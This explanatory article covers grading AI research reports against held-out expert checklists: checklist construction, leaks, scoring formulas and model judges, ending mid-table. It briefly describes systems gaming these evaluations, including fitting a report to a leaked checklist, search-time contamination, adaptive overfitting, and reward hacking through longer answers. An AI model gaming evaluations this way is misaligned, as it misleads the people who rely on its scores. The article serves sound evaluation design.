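# Grading AI research reports against a hidden checklist, and how the checklist leaks

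## What is a held-out checklist, and what does it measure?

An AI research system takes a question, searches the web or a collection of documents, and writes a report with citations. Grading these reports is difficult because two good reports on the same question can differ in length, order and emphasis, and the grader has no model answer to compare them with. Many evaluators therefore have experts write a checklist of the facts a good report should contain, and a judge counts how many of them each report covers. The checklist is held out if neither the research system nor the people building it can see it until the system is final.

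### One request, two items

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for search technology. In 2024, it added a report-writing task to NeuCLIR, its track on searching across languages. Systems had to write English reports from about ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a request titled "Roundup cases and Bayer" as an example of the broad subjects in the collection. The request concerns the lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller from Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018.

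For each request, NIST's assessors wrote questions that a good report should answer. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints two of the questions for the Roundup request: "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" and "How much did the court order Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson?" According to the law firm TruLaw, a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million in August 2018, and the court later reduced the sum. Because more than one figure is in circulation, whoever writes such an item has to decide which answers count. NeuCLIR's items allow for this by pairing each question with a list of accepted answers.

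The report in this case comes from CRUCIBLE, a research system that Dietz and colleagues built to study this kind of grading. One of its sentences states that Bayer has lost three Roundup cases in which the complainant alleged that the weedkiller contained glyphosate, a carcinogenic ingredient. CRUCIBLE produced the sentence to answer a question from its own list about how many cases Bayer had lost. The sentence also satisfies the first checklist item, because it tells the reader what the lawsuits allege, but it does not satisfy the item about Johnson. If the checklist held only these two items and the report only this sentence, the report would cover one of two items, for a recall of 50 per cent.

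Real checklists are longer. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of just under 14 questions per request, and the best systems in the 2024 task covered fewer than half of the questions.

### Who sees what

The system under test is the research system whose reports the judge grades, including its model, prompts and tools. The developer is whoever trains, prompts or tunes it. The request is the research question the system receives, and the checklist is the fixed list of items that experts wrote for that request. Researchers also call the checklist a rubric or a nugget bank, and an item a nugget or a criterion. An item is usually one fact that a judge can mark as present or absent. Recall is the share of a checklist's items that a report covers.

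In a sound test these parties have different access:

| Party | Task | Sees the request? | Sees the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item authors | Write the checklist, and often the request too | Yes | Yes |
| Judge (a person or a language model) | Decides whether a report satisfies each item | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Builds and tunes the system | Preferably only once the system is final | Only once the system is final |
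| System under test | Searches and writes the report | Yes | No |

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024), which set out the design NeuCLIR based its grading on, states the rule in the last row most plainly. The automated report writer "must know nothing about the nuggets", which only the assessor knows. NeuCLIR's organisers followed this rule by sending teams the request and withholding the questions and answers. TREC also takes some account of whether developers have read the test requests. In NeuCLIR's search tasks, a submission counted as "manual" if someone's review of the requests had influenced the system's design.

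Real projects do not always separate the parties this fully. CRUCIBLE's developers worked closely with NeuCLIR's organisers and with the developers of AutoARGUE, the software that used a language model to grade CRUCIBLE's reports. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that this closeness may have distorted their results.

The system has to see the request, because the request is the task. One NeuCLIR request comes from a Hollywood reporter who is writing about *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar*. The reporter wants to know, in at most 2,000 characters, when each was the highest-grossing film and what "manipulations" brought moviegoers back to the cinema. Without this text, a system could not know whom it was writing for, what to look up or when to stop. The checklist, which Mayfield and colleagues reproduce, contains the facts the system is supposed to find, such as that *Endgame* became the highest-grossing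 film in 2019 and that the studio added six minutes of footage to achieve this. A system that saw the checklist would already know about the six minutes and would not need to search.

The questions have to be hidden along with the answers, because they can reveal what a report should cover. One question asks what studio executives did to *Endgame* to make it the highest-grossing film, and a system could learn from that wording which film to examine and that the film itself changed. A hidden item is fair only if a careful reader of the request could see that the requester would want it, so Mayfield and colleagues limit the answers to information that a reasonable person would expect in a report on that request.

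### The checklist as a sample

No checklist contains everything worth saying. Mayfield and colleagues treat items as opinion, because the assessor picks what they consider essential and another informed person would pick somewhat differently. When grading NeuCLIR reports, assessors marked sentences containing a crucial fact that should have been on the checklist but wasn't. Lawrie and colleagues report an average of 1.6 such omissions per report for the Chinese collection, 1.9 for the Persian and 0.6 for the Russian, counting only facts supported by their citations.

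Recall therefore works like an opinion poll. A pollster questions a thousand voters to learn what millions think, and the method fails if a campaign finds out who the thousand are and canvasses only them.

Suppose that 100 facts would be worth including in a report, that 14 of them are on the checklist, and that a report contains 50 of the 100. If the report's selection of facts is independent of which 14 are on the checklist, it will cover about 7 of the 14. In general, under this independence, a report that contains a share *p* of the worthwhile facts has an expected recall of *p*. But a system that has the checklist can write a report of exactly those 14 facts. That report's recall is 100 per cent, though it covers only 14 per cent of the worthwhile facts, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell it from an excellent report.

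Recall also depends on which facts happen to reach the list. In the example, this chance variation has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for a single request and about 3 points for the average over 19 requests, the number in *Insider Knowledge*. This is one reason evaluators average over many requests before they compare systems.

Experts choose checklist items they consider important rather than drawing them at random. A good system also favours important facts, so recall estimates coverage of the kind of fact that an expert would call essential, as intended. The estimate breaks down when the report and the checklist agree because information passed from one to the other, but agreement alone does not prove that this happened. CRUCIBLE came up with the question about Johnson's award without having seen the checklist. A system that works out from the news coverage that the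 Johnson verdict matters has done what the test is meant to reward. By contrast, when Dietz and colleagues gave CRUCIBLE the whole checklist as an experiment, its scores came close to perfect.

A leak is any path by which information about the checklist reaches the system or its developer, whether or not anyone intended it. The firewall is the set of rules and technical barriers that keeps the checklist from them. Some faults have names of their own:

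- Circularity arises when a system uses the same model, prompts or items that later grade it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares it to a fifth-grader who grades their own essays.
- Search-time contamination happens when a system finds test material on the web while it is taking the test.
- Adaptive overfitting is a rise in test score that comes from repeated choices made after seeing earlier scores and does not carry over to new requests. A developer who tries thirty prompts and keeps the one with the best recall may never have read an item, yet the scores have guided the choice.

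### Where the method came from

TREC's early question-answering tests needed no checklists because each question had a short answer that was right or wrong. Single-answer benchmarks still work this way, and they hide only the answer from the system. A held-out checklist hides the question too. For example, "When did Avatar first become the highest grossing film?" could be a question in a single-answer benchmark, but it is also an item in the Hollywood checklist, where the system isn't shown it and has to work out for itself that the date belongs in the report.

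An answer to a question such as "What is mold?" or "Who is Colin Powell?" can be partly good. Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran a pilot with 25 such questions to prepare for TREC 2003. Her paper, *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes how two assessors, working independently, each graded the output of eight systems twice. They first gave each response two holistic grades from 0 to 10, one for content and one for organisation. Then each assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contained or did not, and marked some of them as vital. One list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets, of which three were vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment.

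Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight systems, the two assessors ranked four in opposite order when they graded holistically. When they scored with their lists, combining recall of the vital facts with a penalty for length, they disagreed on only one pair, whose two systems had almost equal scores. The pilot was small, and Voorhees attributes much of the disagreement over the holistic grades to different readings of the organisation scale. Still, it is early evidence that two people can write separate lists and rank systems in nearly the same way. The scores varied more than the ranking did, with the best system getting 0.69 from one assessor and 0.76 from the other. A recall of 60 per cent therefore means little unless we know how other systems scored on the same list.

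TREC 2003 adopted the method for its definition questions. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the final score combined results on these questions with results on questions that had a single short answer and questions that asked for a list. Dietz adds that lists have a practical advantage over holistic grades, because people who disagree about a report can trace the disagreement to particular items. Her lists have "must have" and "should have" items, and also "avoid" items, which lower the score of a report that contains wrong or irrelevant material.

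Researchers working on automatic summarization had a similar problem. People wrote very different summaries of the same documents, so the result of comparing a new summary with just one of them depended partly on which one was chosen. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid Method, which breaks several human summaries into small units of content and weights each unit by the number of summaries that express it. Mayfield and colleagues reprint an example with four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mention that two Libyans stood accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three date the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. The weights measure how widely people agree that a fact belongs in a summary, which a single assessor's list does not.

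Unlike a style rubric, these lists record content. Mayfield and colleagues want to know whether a report includes the required information, expresses it accurately, cites it properly and organizes it in a useful form, but they leave the last of these to other methods. Secrecy also matters less for style. If a developer writes "open with the main finding" into the system's instructions, readers get reports that do so. If the developer writes in the size of Johnson's award, the report gains a fact, but the checklist can no longer test whether the system could have found it.

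The term "held-out" comes from machine learning, where researchers fit a model to one part of their data and measure its errors on another part that played no role in the fitting, because a model can do well on examples it has memorised and fail on new ones. Similarly, NeuCLIR's organisers released 47 development requests with sample reports, questions and answers, so that teams could see what the assessors were looking for, but withheld the checklists for the test requests.

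### Fixed and hidden

A checklist is fixed if every system faces the same items, which makes scores comparable. Whether it is hidden depends on who has been able to read it. A list can be hidden before it is fixed. In the 2003 pilot, assessors compiled their lists after the systems had answered, partly from those answers, so there was no finished list to leak. NIST (2012) likewise said in guidelines for a later search evaluation that assessors would not compile an exhaustive set of nuggets in advance and might identify more while grading. NeuCLIR's assessors drafted their questions along with the requests and revised them after the reports were in.

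A checklist can stay fixed after it is no longer hidden. The teams of 2024 wrote their reports without access to NeuCLIR's checklists, which are now public. Dietz and colleagues chose these checklists partly because they knew of no other public collection for this kind of system whose items people had written entirely without a language model. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets*, from the same year as their paper and largely the same team, still calls the checklists "held-out". That term is accurate for the 2024 systems, but for a system built today it is accurate only if the developer has not consulted the published files and the model has not encountered them in its training data or on the web. Several current benchmarks publish their checklists from the start so that others can inspect the items and repeat the grading, which also lets developers read them before building a system.

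## How do experts build the checklist?

Building a checklist takes about ten steps. Someone chooses the request, reads the sources, writes down candidate facts, splits them into single claims and removes duplicates. They then mark the essential items, set weights, have another expert check the list, set a cutoff date for new facts, and freeze the list before any system runs. Projects differ in how many of these steps they take and how many they leave to a language model.

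### Choosing the request and the sources

Some teams start with a question and look for the facts that would answer it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took ideas for its 101 requests from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started with several hundred questions about AI research, collected from laboratory discussions, interviews and online forums. At least two computer scientists graded each question from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and verifiability, and the team kept the 65 that averaged 4 or more.

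Other teams start with the facts and write a question to fit them. For *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) searched journals, conferences and institutional publications for openly licensed reviews by experts. They kept 132 articles that drew their conclusions from public information, without laboratory experiments or complex data-mining. For each article, a language model then wrote a request that all or part of the article answers.

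Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, chose two Wikipedia articles in each of 24 subject areas. They followed the links from each article for up to three steps, and the model Claude Opus 4.8 selected which links to keep. The same model then wrote three requests around each starting article, 144 in all.

Starting from an expert's article guarantees that the facts exist and that a specialist has spent weeks or months selecting them. However, the checklist inherits that specialist's choices, and if the article is on the web, a system can find it during the test. Checklist writers who start from a question avoid both problems but have to do the research themselves before writing any items.

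### Who drafts the items

Sharma and colleagues, like NIST's assessors for NeuCLIR, did not use language models to write the checklist. One expert drafts a request and its checklist items, a second comments on the draft, and the two revise it until both approve. A third then reviews the result independently and makes the final changes. "Expert" here means someone with a strong technical background who is skilled at designing tasks. The experts worked only on subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them. The project took over 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 items, or about 65 minutes of labour per item.

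Xu and colleagues first used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract 8 to 15 "key insights" from the discussion records, papers and expert opinions behind each question. Domain experts checked the material and added what the model had missed. Annotators with training in AI then turned the insights into checklist items, with one researcher drafting each list and another revising it.

Li and colleagues relied more on the model, which wrote both the request and the checklist items from the source article. The team then tested each draft checklist by grading the article against it. If the article satisfied fewer than 90 per cent of the items on information or on analysis, the model had probably invented some of them and had to start again. This test catches items that the article doesn't support, but not facts that the model left out. Annotators then removed illogical and redundant items, and subject specialists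 spent over 400 hours revising the rest, or about two and a half minutes for each of the 9,430 items.

*DRBench Pro* uses a model to draft its items. Each link that the software kept between two Wikipedia articles becomes one item, used to check whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. The model may use only the text of the linked pages as evidence, so it can't add requirements from memory. ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 questions, allows items from a model's own knowledge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ResearchQA combines these with items from published surveys, at about 7.5 items per question.

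| Benchmark | Team | First draft of the items | Requests | Average items per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR 2024 | NIST's assessors | People | 19 in *Insider Knowledge* | Just under 14 |
| ResearchRubrics | Sharma and colleagues | People | 101 | 26 |
| ResearcherBench | Xu and colleagues | People, from a model's extracts | 65 | 14 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Li and colleagues | Model, with expert revision | 132 | 71 |
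| DRBench Pro | Huang and colleagues | Model | 144 | 306 |

*DEER*, another benchmark for expert reports, has a general set of 101 items. Experts add written guidance for each task so that the judge can catch problems a non-specialist would miss.

The main reason for experts to draft the checklist by hand is to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Sharma and colleagues argue that experts who only review a model's list may accept the model's selection of items as the ones that matter. This is plausible, because judging a fact on the page is easier than noticing a missing one. Lists drafted by a model may also be easier for another model to predict.

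In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, language-model judges agreed less with human experts after a model expanded and rephrased finished checklist items. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, probably because the rewriting changed what the items meant. But the experiment tested the rewriting of good items, so it doesn't settle whether experts can turn a model's draft into a good list.

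### Turning a fact into an item

Suppose an assessor working on the Roundup request from the previous section writes this item:

> Discusses the Johnson case and its consequences.

It combines two subjects, and neither is clear. "Discusses" could mean a sentence or a page, and "consequences" could mean the award, the appeal or the fall in Bayer's share price. A report that gave the wrong sum for the award would still pass, because it would have discussed the case. Two items work better:

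> States that the jury awarded Dewayne Johnson $289 million.
>
> States that the court later reduced the award.

A judge who knows nothing about the case can now compare each item with the report. A wrong sum fails, and a report that gives the jury's award but not the reduction passes one of the two items. Adding the city and the month to the first item would make it compound again, since the judge would have to decide how to grade a report with the right sum but no date.

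Li and colleagues require both fixes. Each item must check a single fact or inference, and must state it rather than just name a topic. They would reject "gave reasons for labor loss" in favour of an item stating that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match. They also criticise an item in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that asks whether an answer describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge without medical knowledge would accept the wrong causes. The problem is worse in research reports, where the facts may be too recent or obscure for the judge to know.

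For open questions, there may be no single fact to put in the item. *ResearcherBench*, for example, includes a request that asks whether researchers could redesign the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to process video and audio as efficiently as text. Under Xu and colleagues' guidelines, annotators focus on essential concepts instead of specific examples and start items with verbs such as "explains" or "compares". This gives credit to good answers that the annotator did not foresee, but leaves more to the judge. A compromise is to state the concept and add a few examples in brackets. When Sharma and colleagues did this, agreement between model judges and human experts rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. An item that contains the answer also reveals more if it leaks.

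When every item counts equally, splitting a fact into four items makes it count four times. Li and colleagues require a separate item for every number, so an article with a table of twelve numbers could produce twelve items from the table and only two or three from its main argument. The checklist's author can therefore shift its emphasis without assigning any weights. Removing duplicates fixes only the simplest case, in which two items check the same fact in different words.

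### Marking what is essential

One way to address this is to give items explicit weights. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5. Items weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, so a report without them is inadequate, while items with smaller positive weights are useful extras. Negative weights penalise errors and digressions. Xu and colleagues use weights from 1 to 3, with 3 for points central to the question. Huang and colleagues set no weights by hand, but they count every main branch of the Wikipedia tree equally when measuring a report's breadth, so that a branch with many items can't dominate.

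Do experts' weights match what matters? Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 human-written checklists from two benchmarks of practical work: GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which covers tasks in a computer's command line. For each task, they assembled a panel of five "experts" who voted on whether each item was essential. They converted the votes into a content validity ratio, a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975:

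$$CVR = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *N* is the size of the panel and *n* is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all members call it essential and −1 if none do. With a panel of five, four "essential" votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two give −0.2.

Aich and colleagues then compared how the items ranked by weight and by this ratio. In 12 of the checklists, every item had the same ratio, so there was no ranking to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, so the panel tended to rate the heavier items as less essential. A response to one of those 10 tasks can fail on the points the panel thought most essential and still score well.

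GPT-5.5 invented the five experts on each task's panel, including an emergency-services medical director and a cardiologist for a task on cardiac care. This weakens the finding, because where the human author's weights differ from the panel's judgments, the author may be right. The tasks were also not research reports, and a short list can show a slightly negative correlation by chance. Still, the average correlation across the 48 lists was only about 0.2, so the weights matched the panel's judgments only weakly, even in the lists that passed.

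A team could run the same check with real people before finalizing its checklist. Colleagues who haven't seen the weights would mark each item as essential or not, and the checklist's author would have to explain any heavily weighted item that most of them marked as not essential. Essential items also need enough weight that failing one noticeably lowers the score. In the average checklist that Aich and colleagues examined, a response could fail one of the items the panel considered essential and still keep 95 per cent of the score.

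### Fixing the date and freezing the list

The sum in the Johnson item depends on when the author wrote it. A list from August 2018 would contain only the jury's award, and a later report that gave just the reduced sum would fail. Li and colleagues therefore state the period in the request whenever the subject changes with time, to make clear which facts count. The period needs an end date as well as a start date. One request in *ResearcherBench* asks about the limitations of AI agents in light of research since June 2024 but sets no end date, so a report could cite work that appeared after the experts finished their list.

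Another solution is to give the systems a fixed set of sources. NeuCLIR's systems all searched the same collection of news articles. Huang and colleagues ran some of their models on a copy of Wikipedia from July 2026, but their other systems searched the live web.

If experts freeze the checklist before any system runs, they can't adjust items, even unconsciously, to suit a system they favour. In practice, they often need to see some reports first, because an item that looked clear may turn out to be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues tested their checklist on sample answers from AI research systems and revised the items that caused trouble. They also reviewed items for "discriminative power", the ability to separate good answers from weak ones. Both steps improve the items but also fit the list to the systems that supplied the answers. It is safer to test the items on systems that will not be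 in the comparison, and then freeze the list.

A checklist can change even after it is published. Li and colleagues describe *DeepResearch Bench II* as having 132 tasks and 9,430 checklist items, and no system they tested satisfied half of the items. The company Mercor runs a leaderboard for the same benchmark with 130 tasks, 9,287 items and a top score of 56.1 per cent. Newer systems may account for much of the rise, but the changes to the checklist could account for some of it.

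### Nine ways a checklist can fail

Aich and colleagues sort the faults they found in checklists into nine types in their Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The examples below apply these types to the Roundup request.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives a good account of the lawsuits" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct sum for the award", without telling the judge the sum |
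| Non-atomicity | "States the jury's award and explains why the court reduced it" |
| Missing criteria | No item on what the lawsuits allege |
| Misalignment | "Lists Bayer's other farm products" |
| Rigidity | An item that accepts "$289 million" but not "nearly $290 million" |
| Redundancy | Two items that ask for the award in different words |
| Hackability | "Mentions Dewayne Johnson", which a bare list of names would satisfy |
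| Miscalibrated weighting | More credit for the year Bayer bought Monsanto than for the allegations |

Aich and colleagues tested whether these faults are detectable by adding them, one at a time, to their 60 checklists. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 480 damaged lists mixed with the 60 originals and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time. It recognised only 18 per cent of the originals as sound, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

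A statistical classifier that used 17 measurements of each list identified the fault in 75 per cent of the damaged lists. But it relied on the change in each measurement between the original list and the damaged one, and someone writing a new checklist has no sound original to compare it with. The model's result is more useful in practice because it suggests that asking a model what is wrong with a checklist can't replace the second expert.

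Simple measures of quality can also mislead. When Aich and colleagues merged several items into one, the items' average relevance rose, because each merged item touched on more of the task. A team that used average relevance to choose between drafts would therefore favour compound items.

### Facts missing from the list

Missing items are the hardest of the nine faults to see, because nothing in the checklist shows that they are absent. NeuCLIR's assessors noticed such gaps in their own lists while grading. A report gets no credit for an unlisted fact. If all systems find unlisted facts about as often as listed ones, the ranking stays the same. But a system that reads different sources from the checklist's author may score lower for an equally good report.

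A checklist from a single article is especially prone to this problem. Li and colleagues interpret the AI systems' low scores as a gap between the systems and human experts, but the source article was nearly certain to do well on a checklist made from it. To measure the gap, they would need a second expert to write a report on the same request without seeing the article. That report would also miss many of the items, and comparing its score with the best system's would be more informative than looking at the system's score alone.

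*RubricAtlas* (2026) reduces dependence on one author by collecting requirements that recur across several expert reports and organising them by type. It pools the reports partly because of its experiments with different choices of reference report. This method can reveal that a report lacks a whole kind of analysis. It is less suited to facts particular to one case, such as Johnson's award, because they wouldn't recur in reports on other subjects.

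Even a long checklist can miss important facts. *DRBench Pro* has about 306 items per request, but they all come from relationships in Wikipedia. The software kept at most 50 links from each starting article and five from each article after that, and each request covers ten of the resulting branches. Including a crucial fact from outside those branches earns a report no credit. The best of 16 systems scored 57 per cent on the benchmark's combined measure of breadth and depth, but that score alone doesn't show how many of the omitted facts a reader would have wanted.

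Experts also disagree about what belongs on a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' judgement may bias the results, and that even a human expert's report would rarely satisfy every reviewer on the first attempt. The usual procedures hide this disagreement. For example, when three experts revise a single list in turn, they produce one agreed version and no record of how much three separate lists would have differed. Voorhees's pilot is reassuring on this point, but its questions were short, and a broad research request leaves more room for disagreement. Having two experts write independent lists for even a tenth of the requests would show whether the ranking depends on who writes the list.

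### Requirements the request never states

Many checklists include facts that the request didn't ask for but a well-informed person would expect. Sharma and colleagues call these implicit requirements. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment would also want to know its side effects or cost. Missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of information across sources accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of the failures of three commercial research systems.

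It makes sense to grade reports on subjects the request doesn't name, since people commission research partly because they don't know what to ask. A patient who has never heard of a side effect, for example, can't request a paragraph about it. If the request named every item on the checklist, the test would measure only whether a system can follow an outline. Huang and colleagues therefore told the model that wrote their requests not to list the hidden subjects.

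But a system that leaves out the cost of a treatment may have failed to think of it, or may have reasonably decided that the reader wanted to know how the treatment works. Either way, the omission counts as the same failure. Length limits make this problem worse because, in a report as short as the one the Hollywood reporter wanted, including one fact means leaving out another. A very long checklist also makes it worse, since no one could predict 306 particular relationships from a request about a broad theme.

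The fairest rule is still Mayfield and colleagues' test of what a reasonable person would expect. Li and colleagues' experts applied a similar test when they looked for items that were true to the source article but not essential to the task. They also checked that items about format matched the request. One item in their benchmark gives credit for putting changes in the gold price in a table, which is fair only if the request asks for a table.

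A team can test the rule by giving another expert only the request, without the sources or the checklist, and asking what a good report should contain. The team can keep the unstated items that this expert names or immediately accepts when shown them. It should remove items that only a reader of the source article could have predicted, or give them almost no weight. Most of the implicit requirements that systems missed in *ResearchRubrics* were already optional, with weights of 3 or less.

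## How is a report scored against the checklist?

Once the checklist is final, a judge decides which items the report covers, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. For the invented report below, the same decisions give a score between 44 and 63 per cent, depending on the formula, and a poor judge can add 15 points or more.

### One report under several formulas

Suppose a report on the Roundup lawsuits has 40 sentences and 30 citations. Its checklist has 12 items: four essential items weighted 5 each, four useful items weighted 3 each, and four minor items weighted 2 each. The report covers seven items: one essential, two useful and all four minor. It half covers another essential item by mentioning that the court changed Johnson's award but not that the award was reduced. Nine of the 40 sentences contain a fact from the checklist, and 24 of the 30 citations support the sentences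 they are attached to.

| Measure | Formula | This report | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Items covered ÷ all items | 7/12 = 58.3% | Covering more of the list |
| Recall with partial credit | Sum of marks (0, 0.5 or 1) ÷ all items | 7.5/12 = 62.5% | The same, including near misses |
| Weighted recall with partial credit | Sum of weight × mark ÷ sum of weights | 21.5/40 = 53.8% | Covering the essential items |
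| Density | Items covered ÷ sentences | 7/40 = 0.18 | Concise writing |
| Relevant sentences | Sentences with a listed fact ÷ all sentences | 9/40 = 22.5% | Leaving out unlisted material |
| Citation support | Supporting citations ÷ all citations | 24/30 = 80% | Accurate citing |

Weighting lowers this report's score because it covers every minor item but only one essential item in full. Dietz and colleagues graded CRUCIBLE with plain recall and the last three measures, each of which has a weakness. Stating one listed fact in five sentences raises a report's score for relevant sentences but lowers its score for density. Under both measures, a true and useful fact counts as padding if the assessor left it off the list. Citation support is calculated only from sentences with citations, so a report whose only citation is sound scores 100 per cent.

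The half-covered item is worth 2.5 of the 40 points, or about 6 percentage points, so the rule for partial credit needs to be clear before grading starts. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, includes the rule in some of its items. One chemistry item gives a full point for explaining why the traditional way of making a class of compounds offers little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail.

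Judges have more trouble when an item doesn't define a half mark. Huang and colleagues had model judges mark items as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and compared the verdicts with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 items. The best judge's agreement with the labels was 0.81 with three levels and 0.89 when "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied", on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the increase arises simply because two categories leave fewer ways to disagree than three, but they still chose to give no partial credit.

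Wang and colleagues also set a pass mark. Each of their research problems is worth 10 points, and an answer needs at least 7 to pass. The Roundup report would get 5.4 on that scale and fail. A pass mark suits a reader who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to use, but it discards a lot of information. A system that gets 6.5 points on every problem has a pass rate of zero, while one that gets 7 on half the problems and nothing on the rest has a pass rate of 50 per cent. Near the pass mark, one mistake by the judge can turn a fail into a pass.

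Negative items complicate the formula because evaluators handle them in two ways. HealthBench subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive points alone. Suppose the Roundup checklist also has two negative items, weighted −4 and −2, and the report commits the first error. Its score falls to (21.5 − 4)/40, or 43.8 per cent. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give points for each error that an answer avoids:

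$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item *i*, and $g_i$ is 1 if the item's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If we keep the half mark, the Roundup report now scores (21.5 + 2)/46, or 51.1 per cent. A blank page would score 13 per cent for avoiding both errors. The difference is larger on real checklists. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one small model's HealthBench answers both ways and got 21 per cent with HealthBench's formula and 47 per cent with their own.

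All these formulas treat the items as unrelated. Huang and colleagues instead use the links between their items to calculate breadth, *B*, and depth, *D*, and take $\sqrt{BD}$ as the overall score, so a report can't make up for shallow coverage with breadth alone. A fact at the end of a chain earns less if the report skips the links before it. Three experts rated 72 reports on 12 requests, and the formula's ranking of the reports on each request had an average correlation of 0.83 with theirs, against 0.60 for the plain share of items covered. The experts had also rated breadth and depth separately, which may have led them to think in the formula's terms, but 0.60 is still a modest correlation for the plain share of items covered.

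### Why recall rewards length

Adding a sentence can raise a report's recall but can't lower it. The first 40 sentences of the Roundup report covered 7 of the 12 items. If another 40 sentences covered the same share of the remaining five, the report would be twice as long and cover about three more items, and its recall would rise from 58 to 83 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed this pattern in a model they trained on checklist scores. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, length had a correlation of about 0.5 with the share of content items satisfied and almost no correlation with the share of errors avoided. Training changed more than length, so this doesn't prove that the added length raised the scores, but it is consistent with the scoring arithmetic.

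A judge could also prefer long answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, which two families of language models answered and graded. On any one question, longer answers usually scored higher, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But both families averaged about 87 per cent, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's. The judges seem to have given marks for content, and longer answers to the same question tended to have more of it. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher on recall even with an unbiased judge.

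A length limit in the request is the simplest remedy. Dietz and colleagues tested CRUCIBLE with limits of 2,000, 10,000 and a million characters, which lets them compare reports written under the same limit. Another option is to include length in the score, as TREC did for its definition questions with a version of the F-measure. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) gives the general formula, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*. In its more common form, it is:

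$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A β of 1 weights precision and recall equally, and a higher β favours recall. In a search engine, precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. A report has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can say exactly how many facts it contains. The TREC score therefore uses a length allowance that grows with the number of items the report covers. Precision is 1 if the report stays within the allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the report's length.

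This example assumes 150 characters per sentence and an allowance of 100 characters per covered item. The Roundup report has 6,000 characters and an allowance of 700, so its precision is 0.12. The table compares it with a version that keeps only the nine sentences with listed facts, and with the 80-sentence version. Recall here counts all 12 items, whereas TREC counted only the vital ones.

| Version | Recall | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
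|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sentences | 58% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 40 sentences | 58% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 80 sentences | 83% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Both versions of the F-measure reward cutting sentences that contain nothing on the list. But doubling the report's length raises the score slightly when β is 3, because the gain in recall outweighs the loss in precision, and lowers it when β is 1. An allowance this tight suits a short definition, but a research report needs room for context and caveats, so an evaluator would have to set a larger allowance or rely on a length limit.

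### How a language model judges a report

A model judge usually receives the request, the report and the checklist items, and returns a verdict on each item with a short explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judges to accept an item only if the answer meets every part of it, except that one example is enough when the item lists examples after words such as "including". AutoARGUE searches the report sentence by sentence for an accepted answer to each question on the checklist. It uses a separate prompt to check whether the cited document supports the sentence.

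A judge can credit an item that the report doesn't cover (a false positive) or miss one that it does (a false negative). To count these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | False positives | False negatives | Net inflation | Science: agreement | False positives | False negatives | Net inflation |
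|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.4 | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
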